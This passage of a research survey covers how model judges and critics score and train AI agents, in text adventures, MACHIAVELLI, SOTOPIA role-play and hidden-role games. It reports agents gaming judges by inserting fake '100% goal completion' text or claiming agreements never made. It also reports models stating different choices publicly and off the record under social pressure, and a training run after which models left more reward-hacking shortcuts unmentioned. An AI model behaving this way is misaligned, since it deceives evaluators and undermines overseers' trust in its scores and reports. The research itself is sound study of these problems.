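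In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, the critic is an expert model, Gemma 4 31B, that reviews the player's recorded episodes. For every mistake, it writes an explanation and the action the player should have taken. The player then trains on examples that show its own mistake, followed by the explanation and the correction. At run time the player acts alone, so no critic can disrupt it, and the training works only by lowering the failure rate *p*.

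The paper compares this with training on the corrected actions alone. The customer-service column covers airline and retail tasks, and both columns give success rates.

| Player and training | Customer service | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B, before training | 24.5% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, corrected actions | 35.9% | 54.6% |
| Gemma 4 E2B, explanations and corrections | 46.6% | 65.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, before training | 47.8% | 24.3% |
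| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, corrected actions | 52.1% | 31.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, explanations and corrections | 60.3% | 58.9% |

Adding explanations to the corrected actions raised scores by an average of 8.4 points across four players and both environments, compared with corrected actions alone. The smallest gains, of 1 to 3 points, could be due to chance, since the tests used only 60 customer-service tasks and 100 shopping requests. Training on the explanation alone also beat training on the correction alone in all eight comparisons where the player's mistake was left in view, by an average of 5 points.

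The expert's advantage came largely from having the reference actions and scoring criteria for each task, which the player did not have. When the expert lacked this information, the three smaller players' success on customer-service tasks fell by an average of 7.5 points. Even Gemma 4 31B, when given the information, improved by training on its own explanations of its mistakes, from 65.1% to 69.4% in customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% in WebShop.

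## Text adventures with a model that scores the morality of each move

A judge can steer a player without written comments like a critic's, by lowering the value of moves it scores badly. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, used this method to discourage theft, violence and other wrongs in 25 text adventures from the 1980s, including the *Zork* series. The player types commands such as "open window" and reads what happens. The games award points for progress, often regardless of whether the action is moral. In expert walkthroughs, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

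To measure the morality of each move, a team of students spent six months reading the games' source code, more than 400,000 lines, and labelling every morally significant action. Each label records whether the action is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3. Killing a person scores 3, theft 2, and lying or trespassing 1. The immorality of an episode is the sum of these scores for bad actions towards others.

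The labels ignore circumstances that might excuse an action, so breaking into a house is always labelled bad. This makes them consistent, and two annotators who labelled the same 42 scenes agreed on the full label in 95% of cases. In *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) also showed crowd workers 210 labelled scenes, each with the 15 preceding turns for context. The workers found moral significance in 81% of the scenes, agreed with the label on good or bad in 67%, and matched the full label in only 24%. They also disagreed among themselves, with an alpha (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) of 0.30 on good or bad. The labels therefore reliably record what is wrong under the students' rules, but they are a rougher guide to what people would condemn.

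### How a bad score changes a choice

The player has two parts. A small language model, GPT-2, proposes actions that suit the scene, and a second network learns to estimate how many game points each will lead to. The judge is a separate model, RoBERTa-large, trained on short descriptions of everyday behaviour labelled right or wrong. It gives each proposed action an immorality score, which changes the action's value as follows:

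Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ × 1[f(a) > τ]

Here *Q*(*c*, *a*) is the player's estimate of the value of action *a* in context *c*, and *f*(*a*) is the immorality score. The term in brackets is 1 if that score exceeds the threshold τ, set at 0.39, and 0 otherwise. The penalty γ is 10.

The player then picks an action at random, with probability proportional to e raised to the power of the action's value. In an example with invented numbers, the player is standing in a stranger's kitchen and has three proposed actions.

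| Action | Value | Immorality score | Value after penalty | Chance before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take silver | 3.0 | 0.70 | −7.0 | 63% | 0.01% |
| Open window | 2.0 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 23% | 62% |
| Go north | 1.5 | 0.02 | 1.5 | 14% | 38% |

The judge effectively blocks the moves it flags, unless it flags every proposal. In that case, all the values fall by 10 and the player chooses exactly as it would have without a judge.

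### Less harm, but very little progress

Hendrycks and colleagues tested each version of the player from five starting points in every game. They included a "perfect" judge, which used the students' labels directly, to measure what the method could achieve if the judge made no mistakes. They also tried applying the penalty to the reward, subtracting 0.5 whenever the player took a flagged action.

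| Version | Immorality per episode | Share of remaining points earned |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Moral judge lowers values | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Perfect judge lowers values | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Moral judge, penalty in reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Perfect judge, penalty in reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |

With the moral judge, immorality fell by 39% and progress hardly changed. The paper's text gives the reduction as 64%, apparently because it measures the difference as a percentage of the lower figure instead of the higher one. About half of the reduction came from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, and immorality rose in three of the 25 games. The perfect judge removed nearly all immorality, so most of what remained with the moral judge was due to that judge's mistakes.

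The claim that moral behaviour did not lower scores is weaker than it looks, because no version earned 4% of the available points. The expert walkthroughs, which finish the games, have an average immorality of 14.12. A player good enough to follow them would reach puzzles whose solution is labelled immoral, and a near-ban on such actions could prevent it from solving them.

Putting the penalty in the reward worked less well, even with the perfect judge. The player has to do wrong before it can learn from the penalty, and game points can outweigh the penalty. But the penalty in the reward was also far smaller, 0.5 rather than 10, so the comparison does not show that placement alone made the difference. An advantage of putting the penalty in the reward is that the judge could see what an action led to before scoring it.

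When the penalty was proportional to the judge's raw score instead of applying only above a threshold, immorality was 2.42 and progress fell to 3.08%, probably because small errors in the score then affected every choice.

### Judging an action without its context

The moral judge's input was only the word "I" followed by the action. Hendrycks and colleagues do not sort its errors by type, but one of their transcripts shows how it could miss a wrong. In the circus mystery *Ballyhoo*, a blind guard has just torn off his sunglasses when the player types "get glasses". The game blocks this ("You can't, since that would be blind theft"), and the action is labelled a minor wrong against another person. The judge's input would have been "I get glasses.", which sounds harmless. The judge could also make the opposite error, since a command such as "hit switch" may sound violent on its own.

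The judge had an AUROC of 0.725 on actions proposed along the expert walkthroughs, well above guessing but far from reliable. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged 10% of harmless actions. These false alarms hardly reduced the player's progress, perhaps because the player usually had other actions to choose from.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues used Delphi as their judge and had it read each action together with the preceding game text. Delphi has 11 billion parameters and was trained on 1.7 million moral judgements. It was too slow to run at every move, so they used it in advance to train the model that proposes actions. Examples counted for less in training the worse Delphi rated them, so the model proposed fewer harmful actions to the player.

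On their harm measure, which leaves out severity, the new player scored 1.26, compared with 2.16 for a player with the 2021 judge and the same extra training data for its proposals. It also made slightly more progress, 3.76% against 3.62%. Context may have helped, but the new judge was also much larger and intervened at a different stage. When Ammanabrolu and colleagues reversed Delphi's influence to favour harmful proposals, progress fell to 3.49%, so harmful moves did not generally earn more points.

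### Deception, betrayal and trespassing in MACHIAVELLI

In 2023, Pan and colleagues extended moral scoring to MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games in which the player picks from a list of actions. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) compares the published results for a trained player with and without a moral judge. The judge reduced harm on ten of 13 measures, including killing, stealing and manipulation, but increased deception, betrayal and trespassing.

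Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the judge's training data did not clearly mark white lies and omissions as wrong, and that betrayal may sometimes have been the more ethical choice. They lacked the data to check either idea.

Another possible explanation is that some social wrongs depend on earlier moves. "I tell the captain the road is safe" is a lie only if the player has learned otherwise, and a betrayal depends on an earlier promise. A judge that reads only one move can't see what the player learned or promised before it, unlike a judge that reads a whole conversation. This hypothesis still needs testing. Researchers could give the same judge more and more of the story and check whether it catches more deception and betrayal while its record on killing stays the same. Trespassing fits the hypothesis less well, because a single scene can often show whose property the player is on.

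A judge's failure to detect a wrong can explain why that wrong did not become rarer, but not why it became more common. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* that players steered away from killing and physical harm tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative. A judge that blocks killing but overlooks lies could therefore increase lying.

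Mujtaba and colleagues also repeated the comparison on ten of the games, using the original judge. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and the other figures relative to those of a player that chooses moves at random, which are set to 100. The last two columns show the language model Llama 2 7B with an ordinary prompt and with one that tells it to behave ethically.

| Measure | Trained player, no judge | Trained player, moral judge | Llama 2, ordinary prompt | Llama 2, ethical prompt |
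|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 29.7 | 27.7 | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| Killing | 162 | 102 | 81 | 77 |
| Manipulation | 167 | 105 | 100 | 99 |
| Deception | 142 | 98 | 107 | 108 |
| Trespassing | 197 | 102 | 111 | 104 |
| Spying | 130 | 111 | 105 | 112 |
| All violations | 162 | 106 | 104 | 97 |

Here the judge reduced deception by 31% and trespassing by 48%. The paper does not report results for betrayal. The increases in the 2023 results may therefore depend on the choice of games or be due to chance. Manipulation, which can also take many moves, fell by 37%, as much as killing did, which is some evidence against the hypothesis about wrongs spread over many moves. However, the benchmark labels individual scenes, so a wrong that emerges only over a long stretch of play could be missing from the labels as well as missed by the judge.

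Mujtaba and colleagues then built judges that read the scene as well as the action, one for each kind of harm, and trained them on labelled scenes from other MACHIAVELLI games. They found about 90% of the harmful actions on average. The player needs no retraining, because the judge's preferences are simply mixed with its own:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_player(a) + α × P_judge(a)

With α at 0.5, a judge aimed at deception reduced it from 142 to 79. But players steered in this way earned only 15.6% of the points on average, about half of what the unaided player earned. With α at 1, deception fell to 65 and average points fell to 11.9%, which is no better than random play. Players trained with the older judge kept most of their points. The newer judges are more useful when a developer wants to reduce one particular harm in a player that is already trained.

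### Asking the player to behave well

A player that is a language model can be given moral instructions directly. In the 2023 experiments, one prompt for GPT-4 included "Do not lie, do not steal, do not harm others." According to Swoboda and Lauwaert, GPT-4 then did better on every measure except deception, which was slightly worse. It behaved best when the prompt also told it not to care about the game's achievements. Some achievements require cruelty, so without that addition GPT-4 had to weigh two conflicting instructions.

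The ethical prompt had a smaller effect on Llama 2 and again did not reduce deception. Llama 2 earned hardly more points than random play, so its results are weak evidence of how a capable player would respond. But GPT-4's deception did not fall either, even though the prompt prohibited lying, which suggests that judging one move at a time was not the only cause of the failure in 2023. The games may make lying look like the least bad choice.

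### Current models in the same adventures

Language models now get much further in the adventures that Hendrycks and colleagues used. In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models play the same 25 games for up to 500 steps, with the same moral labels but no moral judge. They measured progress by checkpoints instead of points, so their figures are not directly comparable with those from 2021. GPT-5 got through 37.8% of the average game without help and 70.0% with the original hint booklets.

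| Player, with hints | Progress | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.0% | 21.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68.0% | 22.1 |
| Grok 4 | 61.4% | 31.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6% | 25.6 |
| o3 | 60.4% | 17.2 |

The last three players made almost the same progress, yet Grok 4 did nearly twice as much harm as o3, which means much of Grok 4's harm was unnecessary for getting that far. These models are no longer the newest, but the games are still used as safety tests. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter compares leading models on tests that include MACHIAVELLI and the harm score from TextQuests.

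In *Persona Dynamics* (2025), other researchers used the games with a classifier of personality traits instead of morals to constrain which actions the player chooses.

Phan and colleagues used no moral judge, so their results cannot show whether one would still help. But the results suggest that blocking harmful moves would hinder progress least late in a run, when the models advanced little but did much more harm. Between steps 500 and 800, GPT-5 with hints gained only 4.7 points of progress while its harm score rose from 21.8 to 34.7, and Gemini 2.5 Pro without hints gained 2.2 points while its harm score rose from 15.9 to 39.8.

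## Role-played social situations judged by a model

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that many researchers have since used. Two players act out a scene, each with a character and a private goal. Unlike the moral judges in the text adventures, GPT-4 reads the whole transcript before it scores how well each player did.

In one scene, two prison inmates talk shortly before one of them goes to the execution chamber. One player is Sasha, a police officer, who has to persuade Lily, a lawyer, to confess. Sasha's secret is that she once covered up for her brother. The model playing Sasha revealed this in its first message, apparently to set an example. Lily praised Sasha's courage but refused to confess.

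Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 90 scenes and 40 characters, then checked and corrected them by hand. Neither player sees the other's goal. Friends, relatives and romantic partners see each other's profiles except for secrets, while strangers see none of each other's profiles. On each turn a player can speak, make a gesture, take a physical action, do nothing or leave. The scene ends when one player leaves or after 20 turns.

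### How closely GPT-4 matched human raters

GPT-4 scores each player on seven dimensions and gives a reason for each score. To test these scores, Zhou and colleagues had two crowd workers rate each of about 200 episodes under the same instructions. The fourth column of the table gives the correlation between GPT-4's score and the average human score for characters played by models, and the fifth gives it for characters played by people. The last column shows how well the human raters agreed with one another.

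| Dimension | What the score reflects | Range | GPT-4 and humans, model players | GPT-4 and humans, human players | Agreement among humans (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Progress towards the private goal | 0 to 10 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Financial benefits | Money or goods gained or lost | −5 to 5 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Relationship | Change in the relationship | −5 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
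| Believability | Natural behaviour that fits the character | 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Knowledge | New and important information learned | 0 to 10 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Social rules | Breaches of norms or laws | −10 to 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Secrets | Private information leaked | −10 to 0 | 0.22 | not given | 0.95 |

The human raters' overall agreement was 0.503 by Randolph's kappa, a version that treats every possible rating as equally likely by chance. Zhou and colleagues merged the ratings into five bands, so chance agreement is 1/5 and

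actual agreement = 0.2 + 0.503 × 0.8 ≈ 0.60

Two raters therefore chose the same band about 60% of the time. Only 43 of 235 applicants qualified as raters, and the researchers rejected those whose ratings correlated poorly with their own.

Most players leaked no secrets and broke no social rules, so two raters could agree on these dimensions by giving almost everyone the top score. Randolph's kappa does not discount this kind of agreement, which makes the high kappas less impressive. GPT-4 was weakest on these two dimensions. When human raters saw a leak or a broken rule, GPT-4's score was often well above the range of scores they gave, so a good score from GPT-4 was poor evidence that a player had kept its secrets.

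GPT-4's scores correlated most closely with human raters' scores on goals, whether a model or a person was playing. On four of the other five dimensions with data, the correlations were lower for human players than for models, although only 42 of the rated episodes involved human players. Overall, GPT-4 was more likely to score above the average human rating than below it. Giving it a written description of each part of the scale did not help. The correlation on goals stayed at 0.71, and the correlation on social rules fell from 0.33 to −0.59.

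The judge could still tell better players from worse ones. In 20 especially hard scenes, both the judge and human raters scored people well above GPT-4. The judge gave GPT-4 an average goal score of 4.85 and the people playing opposite it 5.95, while human raters gave them 5.25 and 6.53. GPT-4 did worse partly because it bargained poorly. In a scene about a phone for sale, GPT-4 as the buyer opened with its target price of $454, so further bargaining could only raise the price, whereas a human buyer opened at $400.

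### Training on the judge's ratings

If GPT-4 can recognise a successful conversation, its scores can also be used to choose training examples. In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tried this with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. They used only the goal score, on which GPT-4 had agreed most closely with people.

The training had two stages. In the first, called behaviour cloning, two copies of GPT-4 acted out new scenes, and Mistral learned to imitate the conversations that GPT-4, as judge, had rated highly. In the second, called self-reinforcement, Mistral acted out scenes with itself and trained on the top 20% of these conversations for each scene. The researchers also tried each stage alone.

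Across all 90 SOTOPIA scenes, GPT-4 gave the model trained in both stages a goal score of 7.62, the same score it gave itself. Human raters scored 28 episodes from 14 hard scenes, in which each model played opposite GPT-3.5. The table compares GPT-4's scores with the human scores on those episodes.

| Player | GPT-4's goal score | Human goal score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 3.25 | 2.89 | 0.36 |
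| Self-reinforcement only | 3.96 | 3.32 | 0.64 |
| Behaviour cloning only | 4.82 | 3.55 | 1.27 |
| Both stages | 5.71 | 4.29 | 1.42 |
| GPT-4 | 5.89 | 5.25 | 0.64 |

Training raised the model's score from the judge by 2.46 points, but its score from human raters by only 1.40. The trained model almost matched GPT-4 on the judge's scores but was still about a point behind on the human ones.

With only 28 episodes, these figures are imprecise. The human gain of 1.40 narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.059), and its 95% interval, about −0.1 to 2.9, includes the judge's figure of 2.46. Wang, Yu and colleagues do not report a test of the gap between the two, which would be more sensitive because both sets of scores cover the same episodes. The correlation between judge and human scores fell from 0.76 for the untrained model to 0.58 after both stages, but that difference could also be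 due to chance. The better evidence that training widens the gap is that it was larger after every form of training than before.

Most of the increase in the gap came with behaviour cloning. Self-reinforcement added only 0.28 when used alone and 0.15 when it followed cloning. The problem may therefore be partly that Mistral learned to sound like GPT-4 without learning to negotiate like it, and that GPT-4 as judge gave higher scores for the resemblance. To separate this from the effect of selection, researchers would need to train another model on GPT-4's conversations without filtering them by score.

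The partner's scores suggest that the trained model may also have given way too easily, and a judge could mistake a friendly agreement for a successful one. Human raters gave GPT-3.5 a goal score of 2.98 when it played opposite the untrained Mistral and 5.55 when it played opposite the fully trained one, which itself scored only 4.29. GPT-4, by contrast, outscored its partner by 5.25 to 3.64. Wang, Yu and colleagues take the partner's improvement as a sign that the two sides reached agreement more often. Counting each side's concessions in the transcripts would help to show whether the trained model gave way too easily.

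Human raters' average believability score for the model rose from 5.25 to 7.30 after training, and their score for social rules rose from −1.57 to −0.46. In one scene, the player's goal is to injure someone. The untrained model always expressed an intention to do this, while the fully trained model expressed one 44% of the time, the same as GPT-4. But each model played only nine episodes of this scene, and the model trained by cloning alone used more toxic words than the untrained one (7.5 per episode against 3.6).

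### Why selection widens the gap

A judge's score reflects the skill that people would also recognise, plus everything else that happens to raise or lower it. That can be written as

J = S + B

where *J* is the judge's score, *S* is skill as people see it, and *B* is the rest, such as a taste for long replies or warm language. Choosing the conversations with the highest *J* favours those with high *S*, but it also favours those with high *B*. A player that trains on them learns both.

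How much of each it learns depends on how well the judge tracks people. Suppose that *S* and *B* vary independently and are normally distributed, and that the correlation between *J* and *S* is *r*. A conversation that the judge scores *d* points above average is then, on average, only *r*² × *d* points above average in skill. With SOTOPIA's correlation of 0.71 for goals,

r² = 0.71² ≈ 0.50

so about half of a selected conversation's apparent advantage would be skill. This is close to the 57% of the improvement that people saw in Mistral, but the match may be luck. Human scores contain errors of their own, and the purely random part of *B* would not carry over into training, because a player can learn only from features that are actually in the text.

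The same reasoning suggests that repeated rounds of selection become less useful. Once most of a player's conversations are competent, they differ less in skill, so *B* accounts for more of the remaining variation in the judge's scores and the next round selects for it more strongly. A judge validated on untrained models can therefore become less reliable as training goes on, even though the judge has not changed.

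### One judge for training and another for scoring

A later method, AMPO, used a judge in training more directly and took more precautions. It comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*. The player learns to choose how much to think before each reply, from not at all to simulating several strategies. A judge, Qwen2.5-72B, estimates how far the player has achieved its goal before and after the reply, on a scale from 0 to 10. If the estimate rises from *s* to *s′*, the reward is

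((s′ − s) / (10 − s) + 1) / 2

A rise from 6 to 8 covers half of the remaining distance to 10 and earns 0.75, while a rise from 2 to 4 covers a quarter and earns 0.625. No change earns 0.5, and a fall earns less.

In early versions, the player's replies kept getting longer, but its strategy did not improve. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a factor that falls from 1 for replies of 175 tokens or fewer to 0 for replies of 325 tokens or more. Without this factor, the player used 1,617 tokens per turn instead of 647, including its private reasoning, and its goal score on the hard scenes was lower (7.56 against 7.85). Length is one part of *B* that developers can measure and penalise directly.

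Other ways of raising the score are harder to penalise by formula. The AMPO team listed the ones that appeared in its experiments. Players inserted text such as "##100% GOAL completion##", congratulated themselves on a perfect conversation, opened by claiming that both sides had already agreed, or summed up an agreement that nobody had made. Human checkers looked for these patterns in the final model's conversations and found none. This check catches crude tricks, but it would miss a player that had become too agreeable.

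The second precaution was to use a different judge, GPT-4o, for the final scores. On the hard scenes, where each model played against a copy of itself, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 5.11 to 8.06, compared with 6.97 for GPT-4o as a player. Changing the judge removes any advantage that comes from the quirks of Qwen2.5-72B alone, but not any that comes from preferences the two judges share.

The team then repeated part of the evaluation with two more judges, comparing AMPO with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Qwen2.5-7B was the player in both cases.

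| Judge | GRPO, hard scenes | AMPO, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.00 | 7.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.44 | 8.58 |

All three judges preferred AMPO, which is good evidence that it beats GRPO under this kind of scoring, but little evidence about the gap that SOTOPIA-π found. Both players had trained on scores from the same judge, so if that training inflated their scores equally, the comparison would not show it. The check did not include the untrained model. Scores also differed more between judges than between the two methods, with AMPO's ranging from 7.31 to 8.58.

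Three people compared AMPO's conversations with those of other trained models, without knowing which model was which, and preferred AMPO's on goals, relationships and material benefits. One of the other models was the same player before reinforcement learning, when it had only learned to imitate a larger model, so people did see some real improvement from training against the judge. But they chose between pairs of conversations and gave no scores, so their preferences can't show how much of the gain reported by the judge was real.

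The most convincing evidence of real skill comes from bargaining games that the models had not trained on, which were scored by profit instead of by a judge. When the models played buyer or seller against GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-7B's average profit rose from 11.9 to 17.9 after AMPO training, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 3.1 to 15.6. The two sides' combined profit rose by more than the trained model's own, so GPT-4o gained too. Training with GRPO produced most of the same improvement, which suggests that the gains came mainly from training on social tasks and not from AMPO's particular method.

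### Checking a judge against games with a winner

Most social situations have no correct result to compare with a judge's score. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) therefore uses 22 social games whose rules decide who wins, including Werewolves, in which villagers have to find the werewolves hidden among them. Ten models played 4,588 episodes. A newer judge, Qwen3.8-27B, then read each transcript and scored every player on SOTOPIA's seven dimensions.

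For the 18 competitive games, the researchers compared every pair of players who had finished the same episode with different results (15,501 pairs). The player with the better result also had the higher average score from the judge in 92.5% of pairs, counting tied scores as half, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

This validation is weaker than it sounds, because the transcripts included the results. A judge that reads that the werewolves won does not have to work out who played well, so the goal score will be close to a record of who won. When He, Zhou and Sap left out the goal score, agreement fell to 81.0%. Even that figure may be too high, since a judge that knows who won may also rate the winner as more believable or better informed. A stricter test would remove the ending from each transcript before the judge scores it.

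The judge's average scores also ranked the ten models in almost the same order as the game results did, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Averaging smooths out errors in single episodes, so these scores are a better guide to which model is stronger than to who played well in a given game. However, they still have the problem that the judge could see the results.

The games also revealed a weakness in the scoring guide. Every model scored close to 0, the best possible score, on social rules because the judge did not count deception within a game as a violation. That is reasonable for a game about hidden roles, but it means a player that lies constantly gets about the same score as one that seldom lies.

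Secret-keeping is easier to check, because a program can sometimes replace the judge. In Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word, and the others give clues that should show they know it without giving it away. A program can check whether a clue contains the word. He, Zhou and Sap used such rules in Chameleon and in Spyfall, a similar game about a secret location, and found that half of the models gave away their side's secret. Models that kept secrets better by this measure also tended to do better on PrivacyLens, a separate test of handling private information, with correlations of 0.76 for Chameleon and 0.65 for Spyfall. The judge's ratings of secret-keeping in the hidden-role games had a similar correlation with PrivacyLens, 0.77. This evidence is indirect and covers only ten models, but it suggests that the newer judge may recognise leaks better than GPT-4 did in 2023.

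### Training on the result of the game

When a game's rules determine the winner, the result can serve as the reward. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B without a judge. The model first learned to imitate the moves of stronger models in games those models had won. It then played three hidden-role games against Gemma 3 27B and learned from wins and losses, with a penalty for moves in the wrong format. A judge, GPT-6-Luna, scored the players' social behaviour only for the later analysis, so Qwen3-4B could not adapt to the judge's scoring.

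The player's win rate on the three training games rose from 33.3% to 56.7% after imitation and to 81.1% after reinforcement learning. On three other hidden-role games, imitation made almost no difference (38.6% to 39.7%), but reinforcement learning raised the win rate to 54.4%. On the training games, the share of the majority's votes that went to a hidden opponent also doubled, from 41% to 82%. The trained players shared private information more openly, checked one another's claims against public evidence, and coordinated their votes.

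A player can't inflate a reward based on results by flattering a judge, but it can still learn the habits of a particular opponent. He, Li and colleagues tested for this with Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent the player hadn't faced in training. The table gives win rates over all six games, separately for the side searching for hidden players and the side trying to stay hidden.

| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
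|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden players, against Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Finding hidden players, against Qwen3.8 | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Staying hidden, against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Staying hidden, against Qwen3.8 | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the player better at finding hidden opponents whichever model it faced. It got better at staying hidden only against Gemma, so it had probably learned what Gemma fails to notice rather than how to deceive in general. Similarly, a player scored by a single fixed judge can raise its score by exploiting what that judge misses. Training against several opponents might reduce the problem, and training with several judges might do the same in role-play.

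The improvement on new games was also fragile. When the researchers repeated the main training run, the win rate on the three unfamiliar games reached 51.4% after 60 updates, then fell to 38.1% after 180, about where it had started. Ten shorter or lighter runs averaged 45.8%. Training for too long also tended to produce formulaic messages and rigid habits. A reward for winning encourages natural-sounding messages only if unnatural ones lose games, so anyone who wants a believable conversation partner still has to measure believability separately.

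## Whether models behave differently when told they are being judged

The role-play models adapted to a judge by training on its ratings. A player might also adapt within a single episode, without training, if it reads in its prompt that someone is evaluating it. The judge would then be scoring behaviour under evaluation, which may differ from behaviour in ordinary use. The player could change its style, such as by using more formal wording, or its decisions, such as by voting differently or contributing less.

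### Debates with and without an announced observer

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates on whether artificial intelligence has consciousness. In each debate, four copies of GPT-5.2 spoke in turn for ten rounds. The debates differed only in a notice in the prompt, which had five versions, each used in 20 debates.

The main measure was the ratio of different words to total words, and how much it rose between the first and last rounds. The table also shows how much that rise varied between debates.

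| What the notice stated | Rise in word variety | Standard deviation | Average message length |
|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers monitor and evaluate the debate | 24.9% | 5.4 | 1,205 characters |
| The debate is monitored, observer not named | 24.2% | 7.9 | 1,208 characters |
| An AI auditing system monitors it, and no humans do | 22.2% | 9.3 | 1,201 characters |
| Nobody monitors it | 20.6% | 7.7 | 1,198 characters |
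| Researchers are the audience but do not monitor it | 17.7% | 8.0 | 1,239 characters |

The data don't establish Covas and Hidalgo Toledo's conclusion that human observers have a stronger effect than an AI observer. The difference is 2.7 points between the researchers and the AI auditor (95% interval about −2 to 8) and 1.6 points between the AI auditor and no monitoring (95% interval about −4 to 7). The AI auditor may therefore have had as much effect as a human observer, or none.

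Even the effect of human monitoring is uncertain. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the notices describing monitoring by researchers and an audience of researchers differed significantly from each other in word variety. No version with human or unnamed observers differed significantly from the unmonitored one. The ratio used to measure word variety also tends to fall as a text gets longer, because common words repeat. If messages got shorter during a debate, the ratio would therefore rise without any change in vocabulary.

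The effect on message length was clearer but small. Messages were about 3% longer in debates with an audience than in all the other versions. They were almost the same length with an AI auditor or human observers as with no monitoring. The emotional tone of the messages, which a program scored from their wording, did not differ significantly between versions.

The paper also reports a second run of four of the versions. Three averages matched the first run's to a tenth of a point, and the fourth was within half a point. Given how much scores varied between debates, averages of 20 debates should typically differ by one or two points between independent runs, so the second run may not have been fully independent.

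These are all changes of style. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo read the messages and found the same philosophical positions, argued at a similar depth, whatever the notice stated. Monitored debates used more numbered lists and headings and less flowing prose than unmonitored ones. A judge that favours structured replies might therefore score the monitored debates higher even though their arguments were no better. But the players had no vote to cast or action to take, so the experiment could not detect a change in their decisions. The paper's warning that AI auditors may miss behaviour that human auditors would see therefore goes well beyond its evidence.

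### When open disagreement has a cost

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, measured players' stated decisions. Two copies of a model took different roles in a dispute over a promotion, the endorsement of a bill or the submission of a manuscript. On each turn, a player stated its choice twice, once publicly to the other player and once "off the record", which the prompt described as confidential. Only public statements entered the shared history, so the two requests had different audiences but the same facts and earlier conversation.

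Some versions added a fact that made open disagreement risky for one player, such as an obligation to a sponsor or a future grant application. Others added a fact that supported the position that player's role already favoured. No prompt instructed the players to agree, persuade or win. The study covered ten models and 750 runs of five rounds each.

The table shows how often the targeted player's two choices differed. The last column shows how often a language-inference model classed the two explanations that followed the choices as contradictory.

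| Added fact | Choices differed | Explanations contradicted each other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| Supports the player's own position | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Makes disagreement costly | 39.9% | 19.4% |

An audience made almost no difference to the choices of the other player, which faced no social penalty for disagreeing. That player gave different choices in only 0.6% of turns, even when its partner was under pressure. An audience therefore seems to change decisions mainly when the player has something to lose by disagreeing in front of it. Telling a player that a neutral judge is watching may have much less effect than telling it that the judge controls its next promotion.

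Models varied widely in how often their choices differed under pressure, from about 91% of turns for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 78% for Grok 4 and 63% for GPT-5.4 to 13% for GPT-OSS-120B and 9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some models also responded differently to past and future pressures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's choices differed in 30.7% of turns when the pressure came from a past event, but never when it came from an expected one. Each of these two figures comes from only 15 runs, and turns within a run are not independent, so small differences between models are not reliable. The overall rise from 2.8% to 39.9% is far too large to be due to chance.

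A player would score zero whether it disagreed openly in both statements or gave in to the pressure in both, so a low rate does not show that a model disagreed in public. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would also need to compare each model's public choices with and without the pressure.

In some off-the-record statements, players gave a reason for the difference. In the promotion dispute, one player wrote that it had "publicly aligned with the committee to maintain momentum and honor my sponsor's influence", and added that the evidence for the promotion was still insufficient.

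Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues state that such responses are not evidence of a hidden belief. The model produced both statements for a described audience, and there is no special reason to treat either as the real one. A model that plays an employee with a powerful sponsor may write a private objection because such a character would plausibly have one. A secret vote that decided the promotion would be a useful further test because it would show which statement better predicts what the player does.

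The result still matters for a judge that reads only the public transcript, because the judge would record an agreement that the player would often not support when asked privately.

Training can also change what a model discloses. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon about a small training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Google found that wording associated with reward hacking (earning a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended) became 61% rarer, but the share of such shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

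### A manager who is also a player

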